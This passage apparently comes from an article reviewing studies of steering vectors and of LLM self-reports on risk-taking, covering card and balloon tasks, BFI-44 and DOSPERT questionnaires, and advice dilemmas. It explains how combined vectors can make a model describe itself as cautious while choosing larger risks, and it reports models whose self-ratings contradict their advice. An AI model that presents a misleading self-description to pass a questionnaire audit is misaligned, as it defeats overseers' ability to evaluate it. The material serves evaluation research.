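- Task instructions, such as a command to flip as many cards as possible, contrasted with a command to flip very few.
- The model's own choices, taken from activations on card boards where it would turn many cards and boards where it would turn few.
- Descriptions of a risk-taker, such as someone who bets a large sum on one hand of cards.
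- Big Five profiles typical of risk-takers, such as outgoing and careless, with no mention of risk.

The card task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task measured behavior. In the balloon task, each pump earns money but may burst the balloon and lose everything earned. Two questionnaires measured self-reported risk-taking. The BFI-44 has 44 general statements about personality and was scored by how closely the answers fit a risk-taker's profile. DOSPERT asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky things.

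The researchers read all scores from the model's answer probabilities. For the cards, the score was the log-odds of turning more than half:

score = log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 or fewer)

The models differ greatly in how far any vector moves them. On the card task, the spread of effects was ten times as large in Qwen as in Ministral. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compared each vector with eight random ones of the same strength:

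effect = (score with vector added − score with vector subtracted) / standard deviation of that difference for random vectors

An effect of 1 is the size of a typical random disturbance. A vector counted as working if its effect was more than 3.5 units from the random average in the intended direction. This test applied to every "cell", a combination of one vector-building method, one model, and one task or questionnaire.

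| Source of the vector | Behavior: cells that passed | Behavior: median effect | Self-report: cells that passed | Self-report: median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 (BFI-44), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | – | 1.8 |
| Risk-taker descriptions | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 31 of 40 for both trait families | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | (included above) | 8.9 |

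Vectors from trait descriptions changed what the models reported about themselves but affected their choices no more than random disturbance did. A developer who checked such a vector with a questionnaire would usually report success, but checking it with tasks would show none. Vectors from the model's own choices did the reverse, changing its choices but not its self-reports.

These units measure how clearly an effect stands out, not how much it matters. Two vectors built from card choices shifted the card score by 0.85 and 1.77, which multiplies the odds of turning more than half the cards by about 2.3 and 5.9, respectively. The DOSPERT figure of 33.4 is the least trustworthy because dividing by the random effects made the models less comparable on that questionnaire.

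Weak steering doesn't explain the result for trait descriptions. At strengths from half to eight times the standard one, their average effect on behavior never exceeded 1.3. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models the same descriptions as prompts, which had much larger effects than the vectors at standard strength. On a scale where 50% means that behavior and self-report shifted equally, the trait prompts scored 15%, so they changed behavior a little but mostly changed self-report. The task instructions scored 51%.

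The vectors from the model's own choices may represent how favorable a board looks rather than an appetite for risk. A model presumably turns more cards on boards with few bad cards or large rewards, so the difference in activations between boards where it turned many cards and boards where it turned few could reflect how good the boards were. A model steered with such a vector could take bigger gambles without contradicting its self-description, just as a cautious person bets more when the odds improve. The vectors also kept only 7% of their effect on the other task, which fits this reading better than a general change in disposition.

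### Cues about quantity

Task instructions seemed to be the exception, since their vectors moved both behavior and self-report. But an instruction to flip as many cards as possible also contains a plain instruction to give a large number. To separate the two, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve vectors for surface cues, including one from the contrast between always choosing a large number and always choosing a small one. They then removed from each steering vector v everything it shared with these cues:

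v − Σ (v · qᵢ) qᵢ

Here the qᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the twelve cue vectors. The cleaned instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behavior (95% interval: 18% to 47%), and that remainder did not pass the test at any strength. Vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. A vector for turning over many cards, with no mention of risk, moved the card score more than the risk command did (2.9 versus 1.9).

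Removing quantity may also remove part of the disposition, because taking a risk means choosing a larger number in both tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended policy. A task in which the cautious answer is the larger number, such as deciding how much insurance to buy, would separate the disposition from quantity.

Surface features also affect the self-reports. Vectors for large quantities moved the BFI-44 score by 0.11 to 0.29, compared with 0.15 to 0.44 for the vectors meant to steer. One of the Big Five profiles also shared about as many words with individual BFI-44 items as a control built from the questionnaire. Still, the vectors that moved the self-reports kept about 65% of their effect after the cues were removed, so wording explains only part of the effect.

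### Separate directions for report and behavior

A shared disposition might appear inside the model as one direction that moves both self-report and behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues looked for such a direction by measuring the cosine between vectors, which is 1 or −1 for vectors along the same line and 0 for perpendicular ones. Without the task instructions, pairs of vectors that moved the same kind of output had an average absolute cosine 0.41 higher than pairs that moved different kinds.

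As a more direct test, the researchers removed the directions that move self-report from the vectors that move behavior. The vectors for task instructions kept 97% of their effect on behavior, and those for own choices kept 92%. The overlap between the two groups therefore accounted for little of the effect on behavior.

Vectors that point in different directions can still rely on the same later computation. Removing other families' directions from the model's activations at every layer, instead of from the vector alone, cut the effect of the own-choice vectors on behavior to 40%. Where the vectors were extracted may also contribute to the separation, because the instruction and choice vectors came from the position where the model states its number, while most trait vectors came from neutral text. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the gap between report and behavior,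 since the methods ranked in a similar order when the same texts were used as prompts, without extraction.

Because the directions are nearly independent, the researchers could combine them. With B for a vector that moves behavior and S for one that moves self-report, the mixture was:

v = normalize[(1 − β)B ± βS], with β between 0.3 and 0.7

With the plus sign, questionnaire answers and task behavior moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases overall, ranging from 69% to 89% across models. Increasing the weight on S raised this share from 66% to 87% but weakened the effect on behavior.

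The result isn't surprising, given that Kocielnik and colleagues picked vectors that strongly affected one output and had little effect on the other. It also counts the direction of each shift, so it doesn't establish that a model became cautious in its answers and reckless in its choices. But it is still a serious problem for anyone who audits models by questionnaire. Someone with access to a model's activations could make it describe itself as more cautious, and so improve its questionnaire score, while it takes larger risks.

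### When a mismatch is reasonable

A gap between a self-description and an action can also come from the situation. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, studied this in advice from 25 unsteered models. They turned 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 dilemmas, each with one option that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. Ten people chose the better option in each dilemma. The models had to recommend one option in at most two sentences, and an LLM judge identified which one. The judge's labels matched the researchers' own on all 100 responses they checked.

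In one dilemma, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone asked preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. Taubenfeld and colleagues argue that cases with a clear right answer are a poor test of self-reports. A model might accurately report that it tends to recommend seeing the other person's side, then advise against it when the other person's view is harmful. They therefore compared self-reports with advice only on dilemmas where fewer than 70% of people agreed.

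The mismatch between self-ratings and advice remained. Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice. The June study had suggested, more hopefully, that differences between models' self-reports could help developers choose among them.

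The impulsiveness figures are weaker evidence against the questionnaires than they appear. The midpoint of a rating scale doesn't correspond to choosing the impulsive option half the time, especially in dilemmas written to make both options tempting. Across all the impulsiveness dilemmas, including the clear ones, people favored the impulsive option about 42% of the time, and the study gives no self-ratings for those people. The questionnaires' failure to rank models is better evidence against them, because it doesn't depend on either scale's midpoint.

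A disposition such as risk-taking may also be too broad for any single task to measure. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large human study by Frey and colleagues (2017), in which scores on risk questionnaires correlated with one another, but scores on behavioral tasks correlated only weakly with one another and with the questionnaires. If turning cards and pumping balloons are largely separate behaviors in a model, as the 7% transfer suggests, one self-rating for risk-taking can't predict both.

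The persona experiments included large models, but the evidence on vectors comes only from small open ones, since researchers need access to the activations. The vectors were tested on two gambling-like tasks in which the model makes a single decision. In the balloon task, bare numbers received only about 4% of the probability, so the score covers a small part of what the models would have written. Fine-tuning may have different effects from vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues point to Betley and colleagues (2025), in which models trained on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

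The October study also never asked the steered models how many cards they intended to turn, the kind of question that had worked best in June. It gave them two general questionnaires instead.
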